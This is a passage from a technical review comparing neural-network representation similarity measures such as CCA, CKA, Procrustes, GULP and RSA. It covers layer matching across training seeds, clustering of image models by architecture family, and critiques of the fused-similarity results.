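The ranking changed when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most current language networks. They trained ten networks to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. These sublayers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The probe inputs were 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences.

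Each sublayer normalises its input, multiplies each unit by a learned factor, applies self-attention or the feed-forward step, and adds the result to the sublayer's original input (the residual step). Activations can be recorded after any of these four operations, and the table gives the matching accuracy in per cent for each recording point.

| Measure | Tiny-10 | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | After residual step |
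|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA (mean of squares) | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA (mean of squares) | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
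| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Every measure is far more accurate than chance, and linear CKA is no longer clearly the best. After the residual step, linear CKA correctly matches 73.6 per cent of sublayers, against 95.2 per cent for CCA with squared correlations. PWCCA, which was at chance level on Tiny-10, is the most accurate after the attention or feed-forward operation. RBF CKA with $\sigma$ at 0.4 is the most accurate in the other three columns.

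The scaling step multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. This is an invertible linear map, so CCA's values are identical before and after it, while linear CKA's rises from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. The learned factors therefore help to identify a sublayer, and any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps loses this information. Kornblith and colleagues found that after scaling, attention sublayers are more similar to each other than to feed-forward sublayers under CKA. This pattern is consistent across runs and does not appear with the other measures.

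Differences in layer width are probably part of the reason CCA fails on Tiny-10 but succeeds here. For two unrelated sets of activations, the average squared canonical correlation is roughly the width of the wider layer divided by the number of inputs, because a wider layer has more combinations of units that can correlate by chance. Once flattened, Tiny-10's first layer has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 units, while its averaging layer has 64. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these two layers would score about 0.33 by chance alone, whereas two unrelated layers of 64 units would score about 0.001. The Transformer's sublayers all have the same width, so none of them scores higher by chance than the others.

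### A new seed against a change of depth

In Kornblith and colleagues' test, all the candidates for a match come from the second network. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set a harder task by drawing the competitors from the first network. Let $A$ and $B$ be two runs and $d$ a distance. For layers $k$ and $l$ that are well separated in depth, they expect

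$$d\big(A^{(l)},B^{(l)}\big)<d\big(A^{(l)},A^{(k)}\big)$$

Changing the seed should matter less than a large change of depth. Ding and colleagues call this specificity against random initialisation. The task is harder because $A^{(l)}$ and $A^{(k)}$ come from the same run and share its accidental features, which $B^{(l)}$ does not share.

They used BERT base networks, each with 12 layers of 768 units, that other researchers had pretrained with different seeds. For five pairs of networks, they computed the distance from each layer of the first network to every layer of both, and averaged the results over the pairs.

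PWCCA clearly failed to match layers across seeds. It placed layer 7 of one run further from layer 7 of the other run than from any layer of its own network, including the first and the last. CKA did much better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other run than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Orthogonal Procrustes distance performed between the two, placing the counterpart closer than layers of the same network only when those layers were at least four or five away.

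These comparisons assume that a new seed leaves a representation essentially unchanged. Ding and colleagues therefore added a test that uses probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a representation. They measured probe accuracy on all 12 layers of ten BERT networks, 120 representations in all, and used the most accurate representation as the reference. They then correlated each representation's distance from the reference with its difference in probe accuracy. Since accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, a similarity measure that is too sensitive to the seed should have a lower correlation.

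| Networks and probe task | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT, SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet-14, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |

The values are Spearman correlations. PWCCA comes last on BERT, as expected, but the gap is modest compared with its complete failure in the layer 7 comparison. PWCCA has no result on the ResNet-14 networks because their layers have more units than there are images. CKA has a small lead over Procrustes on those networks, but with Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation, Procrustes is slightly ahead on both tasks.

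Not all sensitivity to the seed is an error. Ding and colleagues took 100 BERT networks that others had fine-tuned from the same starting network with different seeds. These networks perform about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracies range from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. The distance between two networks' representations of ordinary sentences correlated with the difference in their accuracy on the misleading pairs, at 0.568 for PWCCA, 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA. PWCCA, which reacts most to the seed, was therefore detecting real differences between the networks. CKA is steadier across seeds, but it also barely changes when most of a representation's weaker principal directions are deleted.

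### Later layer-matching results

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a modified form of CKA in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Deconfounded CKA first removes the part of each network's similarities between inputs that can be predicted from the similarities between the raw images. The researchers trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and averaged the layer-by-layer similarities. With both CKA and deconfounded CKA, each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in another network.

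This shows that the correction doesn't destroy the correspondence, but not which version is better, because both succeed. The result comes from averaged values, which can look right even if some individual pairs of networks fail. Cui and colleagues also write that Procrustes cannot reveal consistent relationships between layers across seeds. That is too harsh given the earlier evidence, since Ding and colleagues did find an effect for Procrustes, though a weaker one, and Kornblith and colleagues did not test it for layer matching.

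*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) reports a matching accuracy for Procrustes, repeating the test on independently trained eight-layer Tiny-10 networks using 1,024 images. A match counts only if the corresponding layer is the best partner in both directions. Linear CKA reached 94.4 per cent, RBF CKA 94.0 and Procrustes 66.0, while guessing a partner for each layer would give 12.5 per cent. Procrustes again falls between CKA and the CCA family. CKA's accuracy is a little lower than in 2019, but the two results are hard to compare because the newer test uses a stricter rule and far fewer images.

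CCA scored exactly 12.5 per cent, with a standard error of zero. Random choices would give scores that vary between pairs of networks, so they don't explain this result. The likely reason is that all eight layers have more than 1,024 units when flattened. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between such layers. Every comparison would then end in a tie, and a program that breaks ties by choosing the first layer would be right one time in eight.

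Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani ran the test mainly to check a new measure, the Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS). It compares how layers respond to small changes in the input, whereas the older measures compare the activations themselves. S-RAS measures how strongly a layer's activations respond when an image changes in each of a chosen set of directions and in each combination of them, averages this over the images, and compares the resulting tables between layers. It matched 71.7 per cent of layers with 16 random directions, 85.1 per cent with 768 random directions, and 93.8 per cent, almost the same as CKA, with 768 principal-component directions.

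Part of this success comes from the overall strength of each layer's response. Removing it and keeping only the response's distribution over directions lowered the best result from 93.8 to 78.1 per cent. Averaging over images before comparing also mattered. A version that compared the responses image by image and averaged afterwards scored 83.2 per cent with 16 principal-component directions, but only 46.3 per cent with 256.

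One method for large language models avoids comparing activations across networks. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary of example activations for each network. Their program goes through a text token by token and tries to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few activations already in the dictionary. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new activation, labelled with the prompt and token it came from.

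The similarity of two layers is the Jaccard similarity of their dictionaries' sets of labels, because the labels are comparable and the activations are not. Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries with 600 labels in common would score 600/1,400, or 0.43. Two layers are similar if the same tokens are hard to reconstruct from the earlier ones. Rotating a representation does not change which entries are selected, because the selection depends only on dot products and the size of errors. Uniform scaling can change the selection if the threshold stays fixed.

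Leask and colleagues report that this measure outperforms CKA, SVCCA and relative representations on Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching task. Relative representations describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. Outperforming linear CKA is less surprising on language networks than on Tiny-10, because linear CKA had already mismatched many sublayers in the 2019 translation networks.

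### The order of layers within one network

The layer monotonicity test in the ReSi benchmark is related, but uses only one network at a time. It checks whether similarity falls as the distance between two layers grows. Klabunde and colleagues reuse networks trained on ordinary data, but train new graph networks with five inner layers. For BERT they compare the embedding layer and all 12 blocks, and for ResNet18 the last six layers. They record activations only after complete blocks, because within a block, a skip connection would carry some of the information past the point of measurement.

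The next table gives the Spearman scores from this test for 13 of the 24 measures. Higher scores are better. The graph network is GraphSAGE on Flickr, a graph of linked images.

| Measure | GraphSAGE | BERT on SST2 | ResNet18 on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (norm 1) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
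| Soft correlation match | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| RSA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| GULP (λ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Representation Topology Divergence | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance | 0.82 | 0.54 | −0.00 |
| Concentricity difference | −0.27 | 0.96 | −0.78 |

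RSA and distance correlation, which compares two tables of Euclidean distances between inputs, are the only measures that score above 0.95 on all three networks. PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but almost fails on ResNet18.

The two topological measures perform just as unevenly. Representation Topology Divergence links inputs that lie within a given distance of each other and checks at which distances the two representations form different numbers of connected groups. It works well on GraphSAGE and ResNet18 but not on BERT. Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance builds a nearest-neighbour graph for each representation and compares how heat would spread over the two graphs. Its scores show no relationship with layer distance on ResNet18.

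The ResNet18 column needs some caution because the measures were not all computed on the same matrices. Klabunde and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to a 7 × 7 grid and flattened it. A layer with 128 channels then has 6,272 columns, more than the 5,000 images. For measures that need more inputs than columns, or that would take too long to compute, they treated grid positions as separate inputs and kept only every 49th row. They describe this procedure as suboptimal. PWCCA is probably one of these measures, so some of the gap between its score of 0.11 and RSA's 0.97 may come from how the data were prepared.

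Seven of the 24 measures score exactly 0.55 on ResNet18, including ones as different as linear regression and nearest-neighbour Jaccard. Orthogonal Procrustes and the angular shape metric always agree, but the others need not. The measures most likely rank the pairs of layers in nearly the same way and fail on the same few layers. That would suggest the failures come more from these layers, or from how the benchmark reduces them, than from a fault in each measure.

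Another reason to give small differences in the table little weight is that five layers form only ten pairs, with four different distances. Ties among these distances limit a Spearman correlation over all pairs to about 0.95, unless some similarities are also tied. Several measures still score 1.00 on GraphSAGE, so the benchmark's code must combine the correlations in some other way, perhaps one starting layer at a time.

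Ordering the layers of one network is also a fairly weak requirement, because any quantity that changes steadily with depth will pass, even if it captures little of the representation. Concentricity difference reduces each representation to a single number, the average cosine similarity between an input's activations and the mean activation, and compares only those numbers. It scores 0.96 on BERT, the same as linear CKA and RSA, but −0.78 on ResNet18. Whether similarity should fall with depth in every network is a separate question.

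### Why PWCCA orders BERT's layers but fails across seeds

PWCCA's perfect score on BERT in the monotonicity test is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that, under PWCCA, a new seed makes a bigger difference than any change of depth. This is because the monotonicity test never compares two runs.

Ding and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a new seed mainly adds noise to directions with little variance. Layers of the same network preserve these directions more easily, and measures from the CCA family may give them too much weight. Skip connections make this plausible for BERT, since each block adds its output to its input and so can pass these directions on almost unchanged.

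Suppose each layer has 100 uncorrelated units, ten strong ones with a standard deviation of 10 and 90 weak ones with a standard deviation of 1. When two layers are compared, each unit correlates with exactly one unit in the other layer. In this invented example, the correlation with the same layer in another run is 0.95 for strong units and 0.2 for weak ones. The correlation with a layer three blocks away in the same run is 0.8 for strong units and 0.9 for weak ones.

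| Measure | Weight on weak units | Same layer, other run | Three blocks away, same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 90% | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | 47% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (as a similarity) | 8% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Linear regression | 8% | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Linear CKA | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The Procrustes row uses the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$ after scaling both matrices to norm 1, so higher values mean greater similarity. CCA and PWCCA give the distant layer of the same run a higher similarity score than the corresponding layer of the other run, and the other three measures do the opposite. The margin is much larger for CKA than for Procrustes, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that Procrustes needed a wider gap between layers.

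Within a single run, both correlations would fall gradually as layers get further apart, so PWCCA would still order the layers correctly. The example also fits PWCCA's good results on Kornblith and colleagues' Transformers. In that test, every candidate layer comes from the other run, the weak units are about equally noisy for all candidates, and the strong units determine which layer scores highest.

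Ding and colleagues offer their explanation as a possibility and did not test it directly. SVCCA removes weak directions before comparing the layers, which might help if they are the problem. But it gives equal weight to all the directions it keeps, and on Tiny-10 it did little or no better than guessing.

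## Separating networks by architecture family

There is no agreed way to match layers between networks with different architectures, so researchers usually compare one layer from each network, most often the last hidden layer, which feeds the final classifier. They then check whether networks of similar design score as more similar to each other than to the rest.

### Width, depth and GULP's penalty

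In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) first trained 400 simple, fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The networks had one to ten hidden layers and 100 to 1,000 units per layer, with four seeds for each combination. For every pair, they computed the distance between the last hidden layers on all 60,000 training images. They then drew maps using multidimensional scaling, which places the networks on a plane so that their distances there match the measured ones as closely as possible.

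The GULP map depended heavily on $\lambda$, the penalty on large weights in the regressions that GULP compares. At $\lambda=10^{-6}$, the map arranged the networks mostly by the rank of their representations (the number of independent directions in them). Wide, shallow networks, which have the highest rank, surrounded the others. At $\lambda=10^{-2}$, the networks formed bands by depth, as they did under Procrustes distance, and networks of equal depth became more alike as their width increased. At $\lambda=1$, the map resembled CKA's and sorted the networks roughly by depth.

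We can see why by writing GULP in terms of principal directions, as with CCA and CKA earlier. GULP first scales each representation so that its total variance is 1. Let $s_i$ be the share of variance along the $i$-th principal direction $u_i$ of $X$, and $t_j$ the share along direction $v_j$ of $Y$. The formula for GULP then becomes

$$\mathrm{GULP}_\lambda^2=\sum_i w_i^2+\sum_j z_j^2-2\sum_{i,j}w_iz_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda},\quad z_j=\frac{t_j}{t_j+\lambda}$$

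The penalty determines how much weight weaker directions get. The next table compares a strong direction, with 10 per cent of the variance, and a weak one, with 0.01 per cent.

| λ | Weight of strong direction | Weight of weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10⁻² | 0.91 | 0.0099 | 92 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0001 | 909 |

A tiny penalty weights both directions almost equally, as in CCA, while a large one weights each direction nearly in proportion to its variance, as in CKA.

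The formula also explains the halo. Suppose $\lambda$ is almost zero and two networks each use 1,000 independent directions, with an average squared canonical correlation of 0.5. Their squared distance is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, so they are 31.6 apart. Two networks with 100 directions each and no correlation are 14.1 apart. A wide network can therefore be further from another network trained with the same recipe than two unrelated narrow networks are from each other.

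### Clustering pretrained image networks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then studied 37 pretrained ImageNet networks from the PyTorch library. Most belong to four families: 17 ResNets, eight EfficientNets, four ConvNeXts and three MobileNets. The other five, such as AlexNet and VGG16, belong to none of these. All 37 are mainly convolutional. The ResNet label is loose, because 14 of the 17 are RegNets, a later line of networks that also use skip connections.

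The procedure has four steps:

- Run 10,000 ImageNet training images through every network and record the last hidden layer, which has between 400 and 4,096 units.
- Centre each representation and scale it to the same total variance.
- Compute the distance between every pair of networks, once for each measure and each value of $\lambda$.
- Draw the distances on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together, and build a tree by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest networks or groups.

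PWCCA, CKA, Procrustes and GULP separated the ResNets from the EfficientNets and ConvNeXts in the tree. The separation was clearest with GULP at $\lambda=1$. CKA, Procrustes and GULP also separated all four families from each other.

A t-SNE map can make loose groups look tight, so the researchers also calculated how compact each family is from the distances themselves. For family $k$, with $d_{ij}$ the distance between networks $i$ and $j$, the compactness ratio is

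$$r_k=\left(\frac{\text{mean of }d_{ij}^2\text{ over all pairs of networks}}{\text{mean of }d_{ij}^2\text{ over pairs within family }k}\right)^{1/2}$$

A ratio of 1 means two members of the family are typically as far apart as any two networks, and a ratio of 2 means they are half as far apart.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues plot these ratios without printing their values, so we can compare only their order. GULP's ratios generally rise with $\lambda$, though for the pretrained ConvNeXts the ratio is highest at an intermediate $\lambda$. CCA, PWCCA, CKA and Procrustes do about as well as GULP with $\lambda=10^{-2}$ and less well than GULP with $\lambda=1$. But the paper also describes CKA and Procrustes as competitive with GULP at clustering ResNets, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts, so GULP's lead is probably small. GULP also had several settings to pick the best from, while each of the other measures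 had only one.

The ratio is an imperfect score for this purpose because it measures how compact a family is, not how well it is separated from each of the others. Two families that fully overlap would both get high ratios if the remaining networks were far away.

GULP at $\lambda=1$ can also make a family look compact when its members have little in common. Two unrelated networks that each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions have a GULP distance of 0.14, while two unrelated networks that each concentrate their variance in four directions are 0.57 apart. Networks of the second kind would need a CKA of about 0.94 to be only 0.14 apart. CKA is 0 for both unrelated pairs. The measures differ because CKA divides by the size of each representation's table of dot products and GULP does not. A tight cluster under GULP may therefore partly mean that its members all spread their variance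 widely. The researchers mention the difference in normalisation but don't test whether it affects the clusters.

The grouping by family does not depend much on the choice of probe images. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, but GULP with $\lambda=10^{-2}$ still separated EfficientNets, ResNets and ConvNeXts when the inputs were handwritten digits or photographs of faces.

Networks can cluster by architecture family even before training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave each of the 32 networks in the four families ten sets of random starting weights and compared the untrained networks. ResNets, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts formed their own clusters under CKA, Procrustes and GULP. The most compact clusters came from CKA and from GULP at $\lambda=1$. A measure can therefore pass a test of architecture families without detecting any difference in what the networks learned.

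### Seven measures on 35 networks

The most extensive comparison of measures on model families comes from Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, a preprint that they revised and retitled in 2026. *Measuring the Measures* is an earlier workshop paper on the same 35 networks. They define a family by architecture and training method together:

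| Family | Networks | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, supervised | 14 | AlexNet, eight VGGs, five ResNets |
| Vision transformer (ViT), supervised | 4 | ViT-S/16, B/16, L/16, B/32 |
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 4 | Tiny, Small, Base, Large |
| Swin, supervised | 4 | Tiny, Small, Base, Large |
| Convolutional, self-supervised | 4 | ResNet-50 trained with MoCo, DINO, SwAV, Barlow Twins |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised | 5 | two DINO, one MoCo, two MAE |

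Supervised networks learn from labelled images, unlike self-supervised ones, which need no labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to mix information between them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with some design features taken from transformers, and Swin is a transformer with some taken from convolutional networks, so each counts as its own family.

Wu and colleagues compared the networks' penultimate layers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For convolutional networks whose architecture averages features over image positions, they used those averages. For transformers, they averaged the patch vectors. They then calculated d-prime for each pair of families and averaged the results. D-prime is the gap between within-family and between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread. The table also includes the scores from the workshop paper,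 which covered only four measures.

| Measure | D-prime (preprint) | D-prime (workshop) | Silhouette (workshop) | ROC-AUC (workshop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | – | – | – |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 | – | – | – |
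| SVCCA | 1.02 | – | – | – |

RSA and CKA separate architecture families best, and the two CCA variants do so worst. Wu and colleagues found consistent patterns with images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Ecoset, a dataset of everyday object categories.

Small gaps in the table mean little, because the d-primes for Procrustes and linear predictivity each differ by 0.07 between the two papers, more than the 0.04 between RSA and CKA. RSA has the same d-prime in both papers, even though *Measuring the Measures* describes a Spearman correlation between the tables of dissimilarities and the preprint describes a Pearson correlation. The two correlations normally give different values, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

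### Does a more flexible mapping separate families less well?

Wu and colleagues explain the ranking of the mapping-based measures by their flexibility. D-prime falls from 3.59 for soft matching, which only pairs units with units, to 2.96 for Procrustes, which allows any rotation, and 2.09 for linear predictivity, which allows any linear map. In their account, the arrangement of inputs and the tuning of individual units (which inputs each unit responds to) differ between families, while the information that a linear map can extract is more widely shared. A flexible map can therefore turn one family's representation into something close to another's.

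The CCA results fit this account well. CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps of either network, whereas linear predictivity is unaffected only by those of the predictor, and the CCA variants separate families even less than linear predictivity does. But the mapping-based measures alone are weak evidence, because their three values would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance.

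The ROC-AUC scores, which depend only on the order of the similarities, also count against this account. Soft matching scores 0.8994 and Procrustes 0.8979. If ROC-AUC compares each of the 125 within-family pairs with each of the 470 between-family pairs, this gap amounts to about 88 of 58,750 comparisons. Allowing rotations therefore barely lowers the score, and only allowing arbitrary linear maps makes a clear difference. The gap in d-prime between soft matching and Procrustes may come largely from the scales of the two measures.

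Flexibility doesn't explain why CKA separates architecture families better than Procrustes distance, with a d-prime of 3.91 against 2.96. CKA has exactly the same invariances as Procrustes distance computed after scaling to norm 1. CKA even scores higher than soft matching, which is stricter because it doesn't ignore rotations. Wu and colleagues limit their claim to measures that fit a mapping. CKA and RSA, the two measures with the best results, don't fit one, so the claim doesn't explain their scores.

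Another possible explanation is that families differ mainly in their high-variance directions, in which case measures that give those directions the most weight should separate families best. In the invented example with ten strong and 90 weak units, the weak units had the most weight under CCA, less under PWCCA, still less under linear regression and Procrustes, and almost none under CKA. The d-primes of the corresponding measures rise in almost the same order: 1.02 for SVCCA, 1.55 for PWCCA, 2.09 for linear predictivity, 2.96 for Procrustes and 3.91 for CKA.

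The match is only approximate because Wu and colleagues use modified forms of Procrustes and linear predictivity that average correlations over units, giving weak and strong units equal weight. The explanation also doesn't cover soft matching, which compares units rather than directions.

GULP can be used to test the two explanations against each other. For every $\lambda$ above zero, it is invariant to rotations but not to other linear maps, so increasing $\lambda$ changes the weight on strong directions but not the invariances. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that families generally became more compact as $\lambda$ rose from $10^{-2}$ to $1$. The change in weight can explain this result, but flexibility cannot. The evidence is not decisive, because GULP at $\lambda=1$ also favours networks that spread their variance widely.

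Differences in layer width could also add spread within a family. The supervised convolutional family ranges from AlexNet to ResNet-152, whose last hidden layers differ in width. A measure that matches or predicts units may give lower scores to pairs with very different widths. RSA and CKA use similarities between inputs, so width affects them less directly. None of these studies varied width while holding the family fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

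CKA's high score for penultimate layers also may not carry over to earlier layers. When Wu and colleagues compared networks at three relative depths, soft matching gave the most consistent results of the individual measures, while CKA and the CCA variants were less stable.

### Combining the measures with Similarity Network Fusion

No single measure separated every pair of families well. Wu and colleagues therefore combined all seven with Similarity Network Fusion (SNF), a method from biology that merges several kinds of molecular data into one network of similarities. It works as follows:

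- Convert each measure's similarities to dissimilarities, averaging the two directions if they differ.
- Turn these into affinities with a bell-shaped function of the dissimilarity. The function is narrower where a network has close neighbours and wider where it has none.
- Scale the affinities to form a matrix $P^{(v)}$ for each measure $v$. Make a second matrix $S^{(v)}$ that keeps only each network's five nearest neighbours, with weights that sum to 1.
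- Update each $P^{(v)}$ repeatedly, using the matrices of the other measures.
- Average the seven matrices that result.

With $V$ measures, the core of the update is

$$P^{(v)}\leftarrow S^{(v)}\left(\frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{u\neq v}P^{(u)}\right)S^{(v)\top}$$

The affinity between two networks thus becomes the average affinity between the neighbours of one and the neighbours of the other. The neighbours come from one measure and the affinities from the other six. After each update, SNF also makes the matrix symmetric and adds a small amount to every network's affinity with itself.

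The fused matrix had a d-prime of 11.84 in the 2025 version of the preprint and 12.42 in the 2026 revision, about three times that of the best single measure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the measures containing complementary information. They point out that a plain average of the seven measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1, separates the families less well than SNF.

However, averaging over neighbours can raise d-prime without adding any information. An invented example has one measure and two families of six networks each. The base similarity is 0.60 between networks from the same family and 0.50 between networks from different families. Three networks in each family are more similar to all other networks, which adds 0.04 to every similarity involving them. The other three are less similar to all others, which subtracts 0.04. Each network's five nearest neighbours are then the other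 five members of its family.

The next step replaces each pair's similarity with the average similarity between the five neighbours of one network and the five neighbours of the other, excluding comparisons of a network with itself.

| | Within families: mean (spread) | Between families: mean (spread) | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original similarities | 0.60 (0.051) | 0.50 (0.057) | 1.86 |
| After one round | 0.60 (0.007) | 0.50 (0.011) | 10.5 |
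| After two rounds | 0.60 (0.001) | 0.50 (0.002) | 57 |

Averaging does not change the means. D-prime rises because averaging removes most of the differences between individual networks, and d-prime divides by the spread of those differences. The d-prime of a single mediocre measure can therefore rise from 1.86 to more than 10 in one round. SNF uses unequal weights and includes self-affinities, so its numbers would differ, but its averaging has the same effect.

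The d-prime of 12.42 therefore cannot be compared directly with RSA's 3.95. The preprint's baselines are the unprocessed measures and their plain average, neither of which includes neighbour averaging, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of combining measures. Applying the same neighbour averaging to RSA alone would give a fairer baseline. The high score does confirm that neighbours mostly come from the same family, because otherwise the averaging would blur the families together.

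Wu and colleagues offer two other checks. The first is the cophenetic correlation, which measures how faithfully a clustering tree reproduces the similarities it was built from. The fused matrix scores 0.982, among the highest of all the measures. Neighbour averaging should raise this score too, because a tree can represent a matrix perfectly if all within-group values are equal and all between-group values are equal. The second check, which is more persuasive, uses brain recordings. SNF was better than any individual measure at matching the same visual area across people and at recovering the known order of the areas. This result does not depend on the family labels, but it too would need a comparison with a single measure after neighbour averaging.

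Several of the seven inputs also give similar results. RSA and CKA are mathematically equivalent under suitable centring, as Wu and colleagues note, and both agree closely with soft matching on these networks. PWCCA and SVCCA agree closely with each other. Fusion therefore counts some views of similarity more than once.

### Self-supervised networks across architectures

In the tree built from the fused matrix, supervised ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers group by architecture. But self-supervised ResNets are closer to self-supervised vision transformers than to supervised ResNets, so here the training method matters more than the architecture.

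Wu and colleagues found that seven of the nine self-supervised networks form one cross-architecture cluster, although they write that all of them do. The other two, both MAE transformers, cluster with ConvNeXt and Swin. MAE (masked autoencoder) training hides parts of an image and has the network reconstruct them, whereas the methods behind the seven clustered networks train them to give related outputs for altered versions of the same image. A shared training objective therefore describes the cluster better than the absence of labels does.

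The result is also less surprising because the training methods overlap. The seven networks are four ResNet-50s, trained with MoCo, DINO, SwAV and Barlow Twins, and three transformers, trained with DINO or MoCo. Since the only convolutional networks are ResNet-50s, the cluster doesn't show that the effect holds for other convolutional designs.

Using five neighbours may also have contributed. In a family of four, each network has only three other members to match with, so at least one of its five nearest neighbours must come from another family, even if the network counts as its own neighbour. SNF then averages over members of both families, which makes the families more similar. This affects ConvNeXt, Swin and the self-supervised ResNets, which all merge with other families in the tree. The supervised vision transformers also have only four members but keep their own cluster, so the setting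 cannot be the whole explanation. Repeating the analysis with two or three neighbours would show how much it matters.

Different images change the picture somewhat. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as probe inputs, the supervised networks cluster as before, but the self-supervised clusters change.

The merged clusters also make the scores harder to interpret. D-prime counts a self-supervised ResNet and a self-supervised transformer as a between-family pair, so a measure that rates them as similar gets a lower score. If their representations really are similar, the lower score reflects a problem with the labels rather than the measure. *Measuring the Measures* notes that networks from different families may sometimes converge in this way.

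### Do RSA and CKA confuse architectures?

The 2025 version of the preprint appears to contradict itself. In the introduction, Wu and colleagues write that CKA and RSA are good at telling trained from untrained networks but often conflate architectures, citing a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues that compares measures with networks' behaviour. Soft matching, by contrast, distinguishes architectural families. But in Wu and colleagues' own results, RSA and CKA separate families best.

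The two findings are compatible because the families in the 35-network study differ in more than architecture. The six families form 15 pairs, of which seven differ only in architecture, two only in training method, and six in both. A measure could reach a high average d-prime partly by detecting the training method, which differs in eight of the 15 pairs. The clusterings give some support for this. RSA separates convolutional networks from transformers, but Wu and colleagues describe the resulting groups as diffuse.

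The earlier study also included untrained networks, which may have affected its comparison. If training has a very large effect on CKA and RSA, differences between architectures will look small by comparison, even if they are consistent. The 35 networks are all trained, so there is no contrast between trained and untrained networks.

Neither explanation supports a strong claim that CKA cannot detect architecture. In the GULP study, CKA separated all four convolutional families when trained, and it separated ResNets, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts even when untrained. It is still unclear how RSA and CKA compare with soft matching when only architecture varies. Averaging over the seven architecture-only pairs would be the natural way to find out.

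### Identifying a known architecture

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) approaches the problem from neuroscience, where researchers often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and treat the best match as evidence about how the brain works. Very different architectures get nearly equal scores on Brain-Score, a public framework for such comparisons. For three areas of the macaque visual cortex, the standard deviation across networks was between 0.016 and 0.023. The architectures may be equally good models of the brain, or the scores may be unable to distinguish them.

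To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They used six networks with very different designs:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional
- CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into earlier steps
- ViT-B/32, a vision transformer
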